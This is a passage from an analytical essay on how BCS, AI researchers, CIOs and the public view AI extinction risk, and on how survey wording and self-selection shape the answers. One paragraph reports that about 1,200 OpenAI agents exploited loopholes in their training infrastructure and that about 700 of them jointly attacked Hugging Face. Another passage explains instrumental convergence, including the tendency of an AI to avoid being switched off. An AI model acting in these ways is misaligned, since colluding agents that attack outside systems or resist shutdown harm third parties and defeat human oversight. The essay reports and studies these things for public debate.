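The argument intensified in the autumn. *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reported that mathematicians had expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of development. Writing for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) said in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that a warning from Anthropic should be taken seriously but not used as cover for entrenching American labs. The science writer Philip Ball disagreed in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the story that AI could destroy humanity one "imposed by the AI industry itself". The industry has an interest in the story, but that doesn't make it false,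 and some of the academics who signed the extinction statement did not work for AI companies.

BCS has continued to argue for professional standards. In *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, O'Sullivan (2026) reports a speech that BCS deputy president Emma Logan gave in Edinburgh on 24 September. Logan compared AI with medicine, where doctors must train for years and answer to a regulator because bad judgement can ruin lives. BCS now leads a consortium that the government set up on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and do what their makers claim. In a new BCS survey, four in five members wanted recognised training or certification in AI ethics.

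In 2023 BCS offered professional standards as an alternative to "AI doom". When Logan argued for them in 2026, he cited AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, that had gone out of control. O'Sullivan writes that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents began communicating with one another and exploited loopholes in the infrastructure used to train them, and that about 700 of them then worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Logan does not seem to have repeated or withdrawn the claim that AI is not an existential threat.

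Such incidents also challenge F-TAG's view that the necessary guard rails were matters of governance and not "technical innovations". Doctors can follow professional standards because medicine has largely worked out which treatments are safe. But licensed engineers cannot apply methods that do not yet exist, and the Government Office for Science warned in 2023 that the technical methods for controlling advanced AI were not well developed.

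## Surveys that asked about catastrophic risk directly

Other organisations have asked people directly whether AI might destroy humanity. Their surveys show how professionals respond when they can choose between several answers, and how much the answers depend on the question. None of them polled BCS members, so the results cannot show what the membership thought in 2023.

### Chief information officers

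The research firm Gartner surveyed 114 chief information officers (CIOs) for *CIOs and AI fears*, apparently through its online community for technology professionals. CIOs run the IT departments of companies and public bodies, so they probably have much in common with senior BCS members. The page has no date, but one question quotes the extinction statement, so Gartner must have asked it after 30 May 2023.

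| What Gartner asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| AI's influence on humanity in their lifetime | 69% expected it to be positive, 11% negative |
| Fear that AI will eliminate jobs | 79% had some, including 46% slight and 27% moderate |
| Worry about losing control of AI systems | 90% had some, including 50% slight |
| Personal concern about AI as an existential threat | 72% slight or moderate, 19% none |
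| Whether reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | 67% agreed, 20% disagreed |

Gartner defined an existential threat as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or limit its potential, and concluded that CIOs were "minimally concerned". That summary is generous because the 72% includes people who were moderately concerned. Gartner could equally have written that four in five CIOs had some concern about such a threat. Only the 19%, or about 22 people, gave an answer resembling the opening words of the BCS letter, and they said only that they were not personally concerned.

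Two-thirds of the CIOs agreed with the extinction statement, though only about 9% had more than moderate concern. Even if all of that 9% agreed with the statement, another 58% must have agreed while being moderately concerned at most. These answers are consistent, because people can think a disaster is unlikely and still want protection against it.

Gartner could have reported that IT leaders were relaxed about extinction if it had asked only about personal concern, or that they sided with the Center for AI Safety if it had asked only about priorities. The sample is small and the CIOs were probably volunteers, so the exact percentages mean little for the profession as a whole. But the same people answered both questions, so differences in who took part can't explain the gap between the answers.

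### AI researchers

The best-known survey of specialists is by AI Impacts, a research group. In 2023 it invited researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 replied. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a later study that adapted the question.

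The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, whereas a few very high answers can pull up the mean. Five researchers who answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce the same two figures, a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Common Dreams, an American news site, was using the mean when it wrote of the "one-in-six chance of doom the average researcher assigns", but the median answer was one in 20.

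In the same survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from AI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Many researchers therefore shared BCS's hope that AI would be a force for good without sharing its denial of the threat.

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024),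 a page on a prediction market, reproduces one of these questions. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median for the worst was again 5%.

Dietterich's objection is strong against that question, because a researcher who thinks such machines will never exist has no way to say so. It is weaker against the question about "future AI advances", which had the same median answer but does not require respondents to assume anything about how capable AI will become.

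The response rate is a bigger problem. Katja Grace, who led the survey, presented the results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), and a reader objected in the comments that only 15% of those invited had replied. Researchers who are not concerned about AI may not have opened the survey. Suppose half of those who replied put the risk at 5% or more, but only a quarter of those who did not reply would have. The true share would then be about 29%, still a large minority, and the median for the whole field would be below 5%. The reader acknowledged that AI Impacts had taken steps against this bias, and 15% is far better than the BCS ethics survey's response rate of roughly 2%.

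AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". Manifold users were still waiting for them in March 2026.

A team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and came to a very different conclusion. Few seem to have raised an existential threat. The team's own account, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers "Our survey suggests not". A blog post, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), puts the share at 3%, a figure that apparently comes from the same survey.

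The UCL survey had about three times as many respondents as the AI Impacts question and did not prompt them to think about extinction, so it is the better evidence of what preoccupies the field. Tech Brew (2025), reporting the first results, quoted the UCL team's complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out researchers' varied views in the public debate.

But the UCL result does not show how likely researchers think extinction is, or that only 3% worry about it, because the question asked what worried them *most*. Someone who is certain that AI will spread misinformation and puts the chance of extinction at 5% might well write about misinformation, which more than half of the AI Impacts respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. The same researcher could count as unworried about extinction in the UCL survey and as a typical respondent in the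 AI Impacts survey.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about specific claims, and 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". This resembles Gartner's question about priorities, which got a similar majority. The statement is also easy to accept, because "catastrophic" includes outcomes much less severe than extinction and respondents do not have to give a probability.

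Severin Field also tested what the experts knew. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to use the same means to reach them, such as avoiding being switched off. Rashik Parmar assumes they will not do this when he says reassuringly that a person can always switch off the computer. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like instrumental convergence. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about them.

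Researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading AI companies that it would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities. Twenty-five interviews cannot measure how common a view is, but the difference is relevant to the BCS letter because none of its listed signatories gave a leading AI company as an employer.

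Sandle reported a more recent majority for slowing or stopping AI development in November 2026, but this is an opinion about policy. It combines people who want a somewhat slower pace with people who want a complete halt, and either group could have reasons other than extinction, such as unemployment or cyberattacks. The result therefore does not show that a majority expect a catastrophe.

### The public and other professions

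YouGov asked the British public about AI in September 2026 and published the results as *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. The poll took place during a week of unusually stark warnings from inside the industry. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called racing ahead at all costs "absurd".

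That worry could be about almost anything. In YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, published the following month, privacy and trust stood out among people's concerns, and half of Britons were using AI every week. The public's worries therefore seem closer to the subjects of the BCS ethics survey than to the risk in the extinction statement.

American polls cover extinction in more detail. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% said it was "somewhat" or "very" likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control. The professionals in the surveys above were less pessimistic, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% probably wouldn't call it "somewhat likely".

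Opinion has also changed among some groups since 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. A poll of BCS members today would therefore be a poor guide to what they thought when BCS published its letter.

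The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked national security specialists to compare the risk of an AI catastrophe with the risk they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the danger at or above their limit. According to the institute's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), 93% of the specialists had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. But a cautious person who sees a 1% risk and a bolder one who sees a 20% risk could give the same answer. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, supported the survey.

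### How much the wording matters

A small change in how people express a probability can greatly change their answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an experiment that the institute published in 2023. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave the odds of some other events as examples, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

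The first answer is far above the limit of one in 10 million that Price and Connelly took from aviation, and the second is below it. Few people have a precise figure in mind for something that has never happened. Someone who means "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" may write 5% because it is a small round number. The 5% medians in the AI Impacts survey may partly reflect this habit, so they are better evidence that researchers take the possibility seriously than that the true risk is 5%.

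AI Impacts' own results are a similar reason for caution. When it asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment because people failed to control AI, the median was 10%, as a comment on Manifold points out. Losing control is only one way that advances in AI could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined, but naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine.

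Questions with only two answers hide these differences. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life…* (2026) asked Britons to call the prospect "realistic" or "unrealistic". Someone who put the chance at 5% could reasonably choose either, just as they could accept or reject the opening words of the BCS letter.

Who chooses to take part in a survey can matter as much as the wording of its questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the answers of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median estimate was between 40% and 60%, about ten times that of the AI Impacts respondents. The wording was slightly different, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, but the paper also attributes the gap to who chose to attend.

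In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Epoch AI considers their views fairly common among people who work on AI safety. Between 38% and 51% of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. An open letter that denies the threat can just as easily attract mostly people who reject it.

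Differences in wording could explain most of the apparent conflict between the UCL and AI Impacts results, as well as the gap between the CIOs' mild concern and their support for the extinction statement. If YouGov repeated its question, wording cannot explain the change among American liberals. Nor can it explain the split between the academics and company researchers who took part in the same interviews. Across the surveys of professionals, despite their different designs, many people who work with AI think a catastrophe is unlikely but still want someone to guard against it.
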